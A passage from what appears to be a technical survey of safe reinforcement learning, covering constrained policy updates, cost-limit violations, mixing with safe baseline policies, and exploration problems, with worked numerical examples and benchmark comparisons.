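CSPO recovered faster in all three tasks, but it did not always have fewer violations of the limit. In Humanoid, CUP had about a third as many as CSPO. A recovery time of three to five epochs still means 60,000 to 100,000 steps over the limit, which would be a lot for a real machine. When a method steers the average cost to just below 25, the cost in individual epochs will often be above 25. A designer can allow for this by training with a stricter limit than the real one, but this sacrifices some return.

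Another option is to make the steps smaller as the slack shrinks, as in the formula for α_max. C-TRPO, a trust-region method from 2025, does something similar with a distance measure that grows near the cost limit. It stayed within the limit in all five running tasks but in only one of the four navigation tasks.

### Starting above the limit

An untrained network may well start above the cost limit, and the guarantee of staying within the limit applies only to a policy that is already within it. A policy above the limit has negative slack, and the bound guarantees a return to the limit in one update only if the target lowers the cost and the excess is at most G_C²/(4P_C). With G_C = −0.5 and P_C = 45, this maximum is 0.0014, so the agent would need 72 updates to remove an excess of 0.1 if these values stayed the same.

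CPO handles this case with a separate recovery step. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FCPO, which uses the same rule for safe and unsafe policies. FCPO maximises the return minus a penalty proportional to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. If the penalty per unit of excess is at least as large as the multiplier of the original problem, the penalised problem has the same best policy as the original. The junction robot's multiplier is 0.57, so a penalty of 0.57 or more per unit is large enough. The agent can compare any two policies this way, even if both are over the limit.

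Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty and the full bound, a policy that exceeds the limit never exceeds it by more, while a policy within the limit stays there and never loses return. The theorem gives no rate at which the excess shrinks. They note that the full bound can lead to very small steps, so the practical version uses a trust region instead, as CPO does. The practical version's worst-case excess over the limit is at least as large as CPO's.

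FCPO was tested on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with a cost limit of 25, against CPO, FOCOPS and two other methods. It had the highest return in all eight and met the limit in six. In a swimming task, its return was 147, compared with 39 for CPO, at a lower cost. It exceeded the limit in PointGoal and CarGoal, where its costs were 29.8 and 31.4, slightly above CPO's 26.5 and 30.3. CPO also exceeded the limit on these two tasks, as it had in the earlier comparison. During training, CPO seldom went over the limit after its early exploration, while FOCOPS had episodes with costs above 100 in the two Circle tasks.

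The final returns and costs come from policies trained with a single random seed and tested without exploration noise. Removing the noise can make a large difference. In one of the Circle tasks, FCPO's return was 96 in the test but only about 47 during training. The results therefore show that FCPO can find good policies, but not how quickly it recovers from an unsafe start.

### Noisy cost estimates

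In practice, the agent must estimate its expected cost and the target's cost advantage from a batch of episodes, and an error in either can use up the slack. If the estimate of the expected cost may be too low by as much as 0.05, an estimated slack of 0.1 could really be only 0.05, and the largest safe α in the earlier example falls from 0.042 to 0.028. If the possible error is larger than the slack, the agent cannot safely take any step that raises the cost.

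Such errors can be large. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, CPO's cost in PointGoal averaged 26 with a standard deviation of 26. An average over 20 episodes would then have a standard error of about 6, and the agent would need almost 700 episodes to reduce it to 1. The risk of breaking the limit also grows with the number of updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of breaking the limit because of a bad estimate, the chance that at least one of 100 updates does so is 63%.

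The choice of estimator can matter as much as the number of samples. In the harder CPO tasks, Achiam and colleagues had to give less weight to cost estimates from far in the future. Without this change, the algorithm greatly overestimated how strongly the cost depended on the policy's parameters and took unsafe steps as a result.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make sure that the errors are mostly on the safe side. They train a network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure. The training deliberately raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions. With high probability, the chance of failure after an update is at most

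χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γM/(1−γ)²

where χ is the permitted probability of failure, ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term is CPO's worst-case excess. A large enough Δ can cancel it, but the agent then also rejects actions that are safe.

The agent also uses the critic when it acts. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate of the danger is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is 1−γ times the permitted failure rate minus the previous training round's rate, with the subtraction done first. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 0.03 and a previous rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. After a round with too many failures, the threshold is negative, so no action passes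 and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the conservative critic on five simulated tasks: a point robot and a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping the block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot walking without falling. The baselines included CPO, a method without a cost limit, a version of that method with a fixed penalty for failures, and a method that used several critics to estimate uncertainty. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better returns. CPO also ended with almost no failures but took longer to reach that level.

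Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, the agents failed quite often at first, because the critic was still inaccurate. The average dropped below the threshold after about 500 episodes. Some early failures are unavoidable in this setting, because the agent can learn what is dangerous only by failing. An agent that must not fail even once needs knowledge from elsewhere, such as a policy already known to be safe.

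### Monotonic improvement as a safety rule

A designer can also include harm in the reward, instead of using a separate cost signal, and call a policy safe if its return is above some threshold. If the first policy is above the threshold and no update lowers the return, every later policy is above it too. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, treat monotonic improvement as a safety requirement in this way. The method needs no cost critic or multiplier, and all the step-size formulas for the return apply directly.

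Requiring that the return never fall is stricter than the threshold requires. In the example with G = 2 and P = 22.5, the return is certain not to fall if α is at most 0.089. If the current return is 1 above the threshold, it can fall by up to 1 without crossing it, and an α of up to 0.26 is safe. The stricter rule is still useful when the exact threshold is uncertain or the current policy is only just acceptable.

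A more serious problem is that reward can rise even when harm increases. Suppose the junction robot loses w reward for each collision. Switching fully to the courtyard raises its expected collision cost from 0.027 to 0.27, but also raises the return unless w is more than 0.72. Monotonic improvement therefore protects people only if w is large enough. With w = 0.7, it would allow ten times as many collisions.

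### Expected cost and harm in single episodes

Both rules control the average cost over episodes. If an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of up to 1, a policy can meet a limit of 25 on the expected cost with no cost in 39 out of 40 episodes and the maximum of 1,000 in the other. If a cost of 1,000 means that the robot is destroyed, the robot will last only 40 episodes on average.

Averages in real experiments hide similar differences. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, CPO's average cost in the PointCircle task was 15, well below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 59. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one test run must have had a cost of more than 200.

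*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Canary, a method that bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which states that the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1+k²). The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

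Assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous, though. Tangri and Calliess found that in two of their three tasks it would have underestimated the real violation rate by factors of about 30,000 and two million.

The experiments compared Canary with CPO, with a CPO variant that limits the average cost of the worst episodes (CVaR-CPO), and with PPO, a standard method without a cost limit. At most 2% of episodes were allowed to exceed the limit. For CPO, each episode over the limit had a cost of 1, so its expected cost was the violation rate. The tasks were EcoAnt (a four-legged robot with a limited battery), a version of PointGoal, and IcyLake (a small frozen lake with icy tiles). The table shows the percentage of episodes that exceeded the limit in the second half of training, followed by the average return, over 30 runs.

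| Task | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%, 1,321 | 3.0%, 203 | 3.8%, 123 | 0.2%, 81 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%, 69.0 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 1.1%, 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%, 1.00 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary was the only method whose average was below 2% in every task. It met the target in all 30 runs of EcoAnt and in 87% of the runs in each of the other tasks, while CPO met it in at most 7% of runs in any task. This caution reduced its reward to only about 6% of the unconstrained agent's in EcoAnt and PointGoal. Much of the caution was unnecessary in EcoAnt, where Canary had a tenth of the permitted violations.

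Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to Canary. The extended bound has the same factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite in the experiments because they did not discount costs, so the guarantee does not apply there. The evidence for Canary is therefore empirical, as it is for CPO.

Canary's main advantage is that it learns from more of the data. If 2% of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 violations, and a method that counts only violations has to estimate the effect of every parameter from those 20. Canary estimates the mean and variance of the cost from all episodes, including those with moderate costs. This advantage disappears when no smaller costs precede the harm. If one episode in 10,000 ends in disaster and the rest cost nothing, a batch of 1,000 will contain no disaster nine times out of ten, and Canary will estimate both the mean and the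 variance as zero.

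## Mixing with a policy already known to be safe

The updates described so far start from the agent's latest policy, so a mistake in one update carries over into the next. Many machines and businesses already have a policy with a known expected cost, such as the controller that ran a plant before learning began. The agent can keep this safe baseline policy fixed and mix each new candidate policy with it. If a candidate performs badly, the agent can return to the baseline by setting the candidate's weight to zero.

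### The baseline mixing rule

Suppose the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode, the candidate with probability α and the baseline otherwise. Expected costs average exactly under episode-level mixing, so the agent stays within the limit if

(1−α) × baseline cost + α × candidate cost ≤ limit

If the candidate costs more than the limit, solving for α gives

α ≤ (limit − baseline cost) / (candidate cost − baseline cost)

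If the candidate policy's cost is within the limit, α can be 1. If it exceeds the limit, α is at most the baseline's margin below the limit divided by the sum of that margin and the candidate's excess over the limit. With a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 4 and a candidate cost of 16, α is at most 6/(6 + 6) = 0.5.

The agent rarely knows the candidate's cost, so it must use the highest cost consistent with its data. If that cost is 28, α is at most 6/24 = 0.25. As more data narrow the estimate, α can rise.

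| Highest plausible candidate cost | Largest α |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 |
| 10 or less | 1 |

The first row applies to an agent with no data, when episodes last 100 steps and each step costs at most 1. Even this agent can try the candidate in one episode out of 16. But if the candidate's true cost is 16, α can never safely exceed 0.5, however much data the agent collects.

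The junction robot's best policy within its cost limit is a mixture of this kind, with the corridor as the baseline and the courtyard as the candidate.

Unlike the bound for action-level mixtures, the rule has no penalty that grows with 1/(1−γ)², but the agent needs an upper bound on the candidate's cost over a whole episode. An upper bound is also enough for the baseline's cost. If there are several limits, the agent calculates α for each and uses the smallest.

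### Conservative bandits and conservative exploration

The idea of protecting a learner with a known default comes from research on bandits. These are decision problems without states, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of that option. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind the revenue of the current one.

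The agent's budget is the amount by which its total reward exceeds 90% of what the default would have earned. If the default earns 0.5 per round, the required minimum is 0.45 per round, and each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. Testing an option that earns nothing uses 0.45 of the budget, so the agent needs nine default rounds for each test and can test in 10% of rounds. The baseline mixing rule gives the same share when applied to rewards instead of costs.

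Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, finds the option with the highest plausible reward. It picks that option if the budget would stay positive under pessimistic estimates, and otherwise picks the default. A simpler method builds up a large budget first and then explores freely, but its guarantee is worse than an unconstrained learner's by a factor of about 20 in this example (1/(0.1 × 0.5)). Conservative UCB's guarantee is worse only by an added term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that some added loss of nearly this size is unavoidable in the worst case. In a simulation with a default worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained version.

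*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to rewards that depend on features of each option, with the company's existing strategy as the baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to decision processes, where the condition is harder to state. An exploring policy may leave the agent in a bad state, and running the baseline from there may not add to the budget for some time. The agent also cannot be guaranteed to always collect at least as much reward as the baseline would have, because rewards are partly random and even two runs of the baseline can differ.

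When a constraint applies to a running total, episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it. This is reasonable for revenue but not for injuries. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving, where avoiding a collision does not undo an earlier crash. The algorithms below must therefore keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode.

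### Deciding how often to run the baseline

Stradi and colleagues built the mixing rule into a learning algorithm called S-OPS, and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) improved its analysis. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the transition probabilities and average costs are fixed but unknown. The agent starts with a baseline policy and an upper bound b on that policy's expected cost, and b must be strictly below the limit. Each episode then has four steps.

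1. The agent looks for a candidate that has done well on the rewards seen so far, among the policies that would meet the limit if costs were as low as the data allow.
2. It calculates a pessimistic cost w for this candidate, using the highest costs and least favourable transitions that the data allow.
3. If w is above the limit, it draws the candidate with probability (limit − b)/(w − b) and the baseline otherwise. If w is within the limit, it always uses the candidate.
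4. It follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode and updates its estimates.

The first step is optimistic so that the agent does not rule out a good policy for lack of data. The candidate may therefore exceed the limit, and the pessimistic third step compensates by running it less often.

With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The regret, the total reward lost compared with the best fixed policy that meets the limit, grows in proportion to √T/d, where T is the number of episodes and d is the baseline's slack. For slacks below 1, the original proof had d² in place of d, so the new bound is ten times smaller when d = 0.1.

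The improvement comes from the mixing rule, which makes the baseline's share of episodes times its slack equal to the candidate's share times its pessimistic excess. The agent therefore runs the baseline often when the candidate's excess is large, but the episodes that run the candidate supply the data that reduce the excess.

The bound is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size. With episodes of 10 steps, 100 states, four actions and a slack of 1, the main term after a million episodes is 20 million, before constants and logarithms, although the regret cannot exceed 10 million. Zuo and Stradi's main text contains proofs but no experiments.

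### Raising the candidate's weight from zero

S-OPS learns about costs only from the real task. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) let the agent prepare in a simulator, where violations do no harm. They assume that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones and that a single policy has a slack of at least ξ in all of them.

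During training, the agent samples tasks until a small selection resembles nearly every task it might meet. It stores a near-optimal policy for each selected task, with its predicted return and cost, and also learns a baseline policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It picks the stored policy with the highest predicted return as the candidate and sets α to 0, so at first it runs only the baseline.
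2. It runs the current mixture, drawing one policy per episode, and compares the average return and cost with the predictions.
3. If they differ by more than sampling and training errors can explain, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next one at α = 0.
4. If they still agree after enough episodes, it raises α and repeats the check, until only a tiny share is left for the baseline.

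Each passed check lowers the highest plausible cost of the candidate, which allows a larger weight under the mixing rule. If training errors are negligible, the first increase is to

α = s / (s + 2/(1−γ))

where s is the baseline's slack. This is the baseline mixing rule with an assumed excess of 2/(1−γ), twice the largest excess possible in their setting. With s = 1 and γ = 0.9, α is 0.048. After that, each increase multiplies the ratio of candidate to baseline episodes by 1.5. Five further increases bring α to 0.28, ten to 0.74 and twenty to 0.994.

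For a planned million episodes and a permitted failure probability of 0.1, the formula requires about 56,000 episodes of checks before the first increase in α. If the candidate's cost is exactly at the limit, the mixture's slack shrinks as α rises, so later checks take longer. α would reach only about 0.56 by the end of the million episodes.

With high probability, every mixture the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour also show that the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy grows with 1/ξ², and that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

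The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe areas. The tasks differed only in how often a move went in a random direction. With little randomness, the best route was a shortcut between the unsafe areas, and with more it was a detour along the edge. The baseline was the best policy for the noisiest task. In ten test tasks, the new method and three others all stayed within the limit, but the new method had about half the regret of the best competitor.

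When tasks differ only in one noise setting, a few stored policies can easily cover all the likely tasks. If tasks vary in many independent ways, the number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of ways, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training then helps little.

### A mixture that appears only in the proof

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline mixture but never runs it. The paper's algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, is for problems with too many states to list, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a moderate number of known features. It handles one cost limit and a fixed starting state, and the agent has a baseline with a known slack of at least ξ.

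In each episode, the agent scores actions by an optimistic estimate of their reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of their safety. Actions with higher scores get higher probabilities, so a larger λ makes the policy more cautious. If the policy with λ = 0 meets the safety limit under the pessimistic estimate, the agent runs it. If even the policy with the largest permitted λ fails to meet the limit, the agent runs the baseline policy for the whole episode. Otherwise, it uses bisection to find a λ whose policy just meets the limit.

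The hard part is showing that this caution does not exclude all good policies. The best safe policy may look unsafe because the agent knows little about it. The proof therefore mixes this policy with the baseline by averaging how often the two policies visit each state and action, as in an episode-level mixture.

Suppose the pessimistic estimate adds a safety margin of U to the best policy's cost, and that the agent has enough data on the baseline for its margin to be at most ξ/2. The baseline then still has a slack of at least ξ/2, and the best policy appears to exceed the limit by at most U. By the baseline mixing rule, the mixture passes the pessimistic test with

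α = (ξ/2) / (ξ/2 + U) = ξ/(ξ + 2U)

For ξ = 6 and U = 9, α is 0.25. When more data have reduced U to 1, it is 0.75.

The mixture earns less than the best policy. With episodes of H steps and rewards of at most 1, the loss is at most (1−α)H. The algorithm offsets this loss with a bonus for uncertainty, which adds at least 2HU/ξ to the best policy's estimated return. The mixture receives at least a fraction α of the bonus, and

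α × 2HU/ξ = 2HU/(ξ + 2U) = (1−α)H

The bonus therefore covers the whole loss. There is always a policy that passes the pessimistic test and whose return, with the bonus added, is at least as high as that of the best safe policy. The agent can search for such a policy directly instead of running the mixture.

With high probability, every policy the agent runs is within the limit, and the regret over K episodes grows with √K/ξ. The agent runs the baseline only while it is uncertain about the baseline's own safety, so the number of baseline episodes grows with log K. The other factors in the bound on that number can still be large. With 10 features, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, they multiply the logarithm by ten million.

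The algorithm had no violations in simulated tests, while an earlier method for the same kind of problem had some. A method for small problems also avoided violations, but its computing time grows with the number of states.

### Switching to the baseline during an episode

An agent can also use a safe policy without a mixing weight. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SOOPER. At every step, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action and keeps exploring. Otherwise it switches to the safe policy.

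Suppose the cost limit is 10, with no discounting. An agent has incurred a cost of 5, and taking the next action and then switching to the safe policy would add at most 4. The agent can take the action because the total would be at most 9. If it had already incurred 7, the total could reach 11, so it would switch to the safe policy immediately. A baseline mixture cannot respond to the cost incurred so far because it draws a policy before the episode starts.

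However, the safe policy must work from any state the exploring policy reaches. The hesitant policy in the tightrope example is safe on the ground but falls if it takes over on the rope. With accurate estimates, SOOPER would block the first step up, so the agent would stay safe but never cross. For their guarantee, Wendl and colleagues assume that in every state the safe policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

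The agent trains its exploring policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the safe policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely earn more by continuing.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with safe policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of the original policy over five runs while staying within the limit. In these experiments, the researchers estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so the proof applies only as far as that estimate is reliable.

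### Baselines with little slack

All these methods must be given a safe policy. Stradi and colleagues suggest that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. Stopping may be safe for a robot in a corridor, but it isn't for a car on a level crossing. Ni and Kamgarpour, and Wendl and colleagues, get their safe policies from simulators or, in some of SOOPER's tests, from recorded data, so the safety of these policies depends on how accurate the simulator or data are.

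Without a known safe policy, no algorithm can stay within the limit from the first episode and still bring its average regret towards zero, even in simple bandit problems. Stradi and colleagues therefore also describe a version that accepts some violations while it first learns a baseline. The bound on the total violation does not depend on the number of episodes, but it grows with 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest slack that any policy can achieve.

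A safe baseline is also of little use if its cost is already close to the limit. If the limit is 10 and the candidate's highest plausible cost is 28, the largest safe α depends on the baseline's cost as follows.

| Baseline cost | Slack | Largest α |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline cost of 9.9, the agent can run the candidate in only one episode out of 181. If its estimate of the baseline's cost could be too low by 0.1, it cannot run the candidate at all.

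Zuo and Stradi address this problem with a second algorithm, MA-OPS, which first looks for a better baseline. It finds the policy with the largest slack under optimistic estimates, and uses that slack as an upper estimate of ρ. If the current baseline has at least half that slack, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's slack. The new policy becomes the baseline if this estimate is at least half the upper estimate. Until then, the agent mixes the new policy with the old baseline under the same rule as before, collects more data and repeats the search.

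With high probability, the search ends with a slack of at least ρ/2 after a number of episodes proportional to 1/(dρ), without ever exceeding the limit in expectation. The agent then runs S-OPS with this baseline, for a total regret proportional to

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

If we leave out the factors for problem size, this is 1,010 for a million episodes with d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, compared with 10,000 for S-OPS alone.

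Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. One of their examples has two possible environments, each with two rewarding actions. One action is very safe and the other is unsafe, but which one is safe depends on the environment. Until the agent knows which environment it is in, it can give the two actions a combined probability of only about d/ρ. If the baseline has little slack, the agent is therefore slow to collect the data it needs to replace it.

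### Episodes that run the unsafe candidate

As with any episode-level mixture, the limit applies to the expected cost before the policy is drawn. With α = 0.5, the agent still runs the candidate, which has an expected cost of 16, in half of all episodes. If each episode is a different patient, half of the patients receive a treatment that would break the limit on its own. Zuo and Stradi's guarantee for every episode, like Ni and Kamgarpour's, also limits the expected cost before the draw.

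In S-OPS, this is mainly a problem early in learning. As the data improve, the optimistic and pessimistic cost estimates move closer together, and the candidates exceed the limit by less. In other cases, an unsafe candidate can stay in the mixture permanently. The junction robot's best policy, for example, still uses the courtyard in 37% of episodes.

Kitamura and colleagues avoid the problem because each policy their agent runs has to meet the limit by itself. A designer can impose the same condition on the other methods by setting α to zero until the candidate's highest plausible cost is within the limit. While α is zero, the agent has to learn about the candidate from baseline episodes or a simulator. If the baseline never visits the relevant states and there is no simulator, the agent may never approve the candidate.

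### When conditions change

A busier building could raise the baseline's cost from 4, its measured value, to 8. If the candidate's cost stays at 16 and the agent keeps α = 0.5, the expected cost is 12, above the limit of 10. If the candidate's cost also rises by 4, the expected cost is 14.

None of the guarantees covers such a change. In Zuo and Stradi's setting, the rewards can change without restriction, but the transitions and the distribution of costs cannot. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from outside the training distribution to future work. Wendl and colleagues allow for a difference between the simulator and reality, but only within a known bound, and assume the real environment stays the same.

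A designer can allow for moderate changes by subtracting a margin from the limit. To tolerate an increase of 2 in both costs, the agent uses a limit of 8, which reduces α from 0.5 to 4/12 = 0.33. After such an increase, the expected cost is 0.67 × 6 + 0.33 × 18 = 10, still within the real limit.

The agent should also keep measuring the baseline. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average cost over 100 baseline episodes has a standard error of 1, so an increase from 4 to 8 would be clear. With α = 0.5, collecting 100 baseline episodes takes about 200 episodes, and the agent may be over the limit throughout.

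Ni and Kamgarpour's check would also eventually detect a large change, because the measured costs would no longer match the predictions. But the algorithm would then discard the candidate and return to the baseline, which does not help if the baseline has become unsafe.

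## What small steps cost in exploration

An agent that rarely tries new actions is slow to discover which ones are harmful. In the two-state example, the new action gains 1 in s₀ but loses 12 in s₁, and the best mixing constant was α = 1/24. With that mixture, the agent enters s₁ in one episode out of 24 on average. It takes the harmful action only if it follows the target policy twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/576 per episode. On average, it first tries that action after 576 episodes, and there is a 5% chance that it still hasn't after 1,725. Until it tries the action, it keeps estimating the action's value at 3, when the true value is −10.

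The mixture earns 1.02 per episode and the correct policy earns 2, so the agent forgoes about 564 in reward over the 576 episodes it waits. After a full update, it would earn −10 in its first episode, which is 12 less than the correct policy earns, and could correct its estimate immediately. The full update is the better way to learn if −10 stands for a wasted afternoon, but if it stands for a wrecked robot, the agent may have no later episodes in which to use what it learned.

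The average time to reach a new state grows exponentially with the number of new actions required. Suppose the agent can reach a state only by taking the target policy's action k times in a row, and the current policy never takes those actions. Under an action-level mixture, the agent reaches that state once every 1/α^k episodes on average.

| Target actions in a row | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 1/24 | α = 0.01 |
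|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 576 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 13,824 | 1 million |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 8 million | 10 billion |

### Slow change and directed exploration

Repeated updates raise the share of new behaviour, but slowly. Each update multiplies the original policy's share by 1−α, so after k updates that share is (1−α)^k. It halves in 7 updates at α = 0.1, 69 at α = 0.01 and 693 at α = 0.001. The number of updates in Scherrer's guarantee for conservative policy iteration with a fixed α also grows in proportion to 1/α.

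Mistakes fade at the same rate. A bad target adopted at α = 0.01 affects only 1% of the agent's choices at first, but it still affects 0.5% of them 69 updates later.

The mixing constant α limits how fast behaviour changes. It does not direct exploration, because the agent picks a target policy that looks good rather than one it would learn from. If neither the current policy nor the target ever takes a certain action, no mixture of them will take it for any α, so something else must make the agent try it.

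A common solution is to add random actions. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) shows that this is generally not the best way to explore within a safety limit, even in a problem without states. In its example, a production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the data-gathering policy must earn at least 80% as much. To guarantee this for any non-negative rewards, every action must keep at least 80% of its old probability. The agent can then choose uniformly at random up to 45% of the time, which raises the rarest action's probability to 0.205. But probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 also meet the condition. With these, the agent collects more data on the rarest action because it takes the middle one less often than under uniform mixing, which would raise the middle action's probability to 0.315.

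In problems with many states, an agent that acts at random may never reach the states that give reward. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two actions move the agent left and one moves it right. If the agent chooses at random, its expected time from the left end to the goal is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps for n states. This is about 3,000 steps for 10 states, 3 million for 20 and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for 50. At a million steps per second, the 50-state chain would take more than a century. Until the agent reaches the goal, every advantage it measures is zero, so it can't tell which target policy is better, and the choice of α makes no difference.

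Small steps can even reduce exploration. In another of their examples, with states i and j, learning to stay in i makes the agent visit j less often, which slows learning in j. Under a gradient method with infinitesimally small steps, the share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, while the average reward plateaued for a long time.

### Restarting from a broad range of states

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to start training episodes in states drawn from a restart distribution μ instead of always at the real start. If μ is uniform over the chain, one episode in 50 begins next to the goal, where a random action reaches the goal a third of the time. Once the agent has learned to go right from there, it can discover the advantage of going right one state earlier, and so on back to the left end.

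The choice of μ does not affect their limit on the number of updates, but it does affect the quality of the final policy. Suppose that no target has a policy advantage of ε or more over the states the final policy π visits when it starts from μ. In plain discounted sums, its shortfall from an optimal policy π* is then at most

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (ε/(1−γ)) × max_s [ d^π*(s) / d^π_μ(s) ] ≤ (ε/(1−γ)²) × max_s [ d^π*(s) / μ(s) ]

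Here d^π* is the optimal policy's state distribution from the real start, and d^π_μ is the state distribution of the final policy, π, from the restarts. The mismatch factor is the largest ratio of the first to the second in any state. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall depends on π's advantages in the states that π* visits, but the agent has made those advantages small only on average over the states that π visits. If π* visits a state ten times as often as π does, any remaining advantage there counts ten times as much in the shortfall as in the agent's average. The second inequality holds because starting in s with probability μ(s) gives that state a weight of at least (1−γ)μ(s) in d^π_μ.

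Suppose γ = 0.9 and μ is uniform over 1,000 states. If the optimal policy divides its time equally among 100 states, the ratio in the second bound is 10 and the shortfall is at most 1,000ε. If it spends half its time in a single state, the ratio is 500 and the bound rises to 50,000ε. Kakade and Langford conclude that policies that visit a large part of the state space are easier to learn.

With restarts, however, only the average return from μ is certain to improve, and the return from the real start may fall. Kakade and Langford note that an update cannot always improve both, and suggest including some real starts in μ. Restarts also require a simulator or a person who can put the machine into each state, including the dangerous ones.

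A designer must also know which restart distribution μ to supply. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learning algorithm can't always find a good one efficiently. Their problem resembles a combination lock, where one sequence of actions earns a reward and any wrong action forfeits it. The observations vary so much that the agent can't tell whether it has gone wrong. A good μ exists, but a method that searches a given class of policies needs exponentially more samples as the sequence gets longer, even if it can query a simulator about any state and action. They describe this as a formal version of the folklore that "policy learning methods cannot explore".

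Even with a good μ, conservative policy iteration needs a class of policies that contains a greedy improvement on each of its members. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a two-step example where the class contains an optimal policy but lacks some of these improvements, and the algorithm can settle on a much worse policy. This happens partly because μ includes a state the agent can't reach from the real start, so data from that state are misleading.

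*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) does without a supplied μ by making stronger assumptions about the environment. Its agent keeps a collection of learned policies and uses them to reach a broad range of starting states. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially when the states form a table or the transitions are linear in known features.

The same lack of signal occurs when language models learn to solve mathematics problems. *POPE* (2026) reports that one model failed all 32 attempts at each of more than half of the problems in a training set. Training on easy and hard problems together sped up progress on the easy ones but often stalled it on the hard ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a form of restart in which the model begins partway through a known correct solution, and cites Kakade's work as a precedent.

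### Gathering data where the next policy will go

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, question whether the policy update needs to be small at all. In their view, the problem is the error of the value estimates in the states the next policy will visit. They show that

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (1/(1−γ)) × (Â − e)

where Â is the new policy's estimated advantage over the current one and e is the average error of the estimated action values, both averaged over the states and actions of the new policy. A partial update keeps e small by staying close to familiar states. Sandhu and Parr instead collect data where the new policy is likely to go.

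The algorithm, stable value approximate policy iteration, holds the current policy π fixed while a second policy β gathers data. π is called the "target policy" because the agent is trying to estimate its values. At first β is the same as π. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent runs β and records a batch of data.
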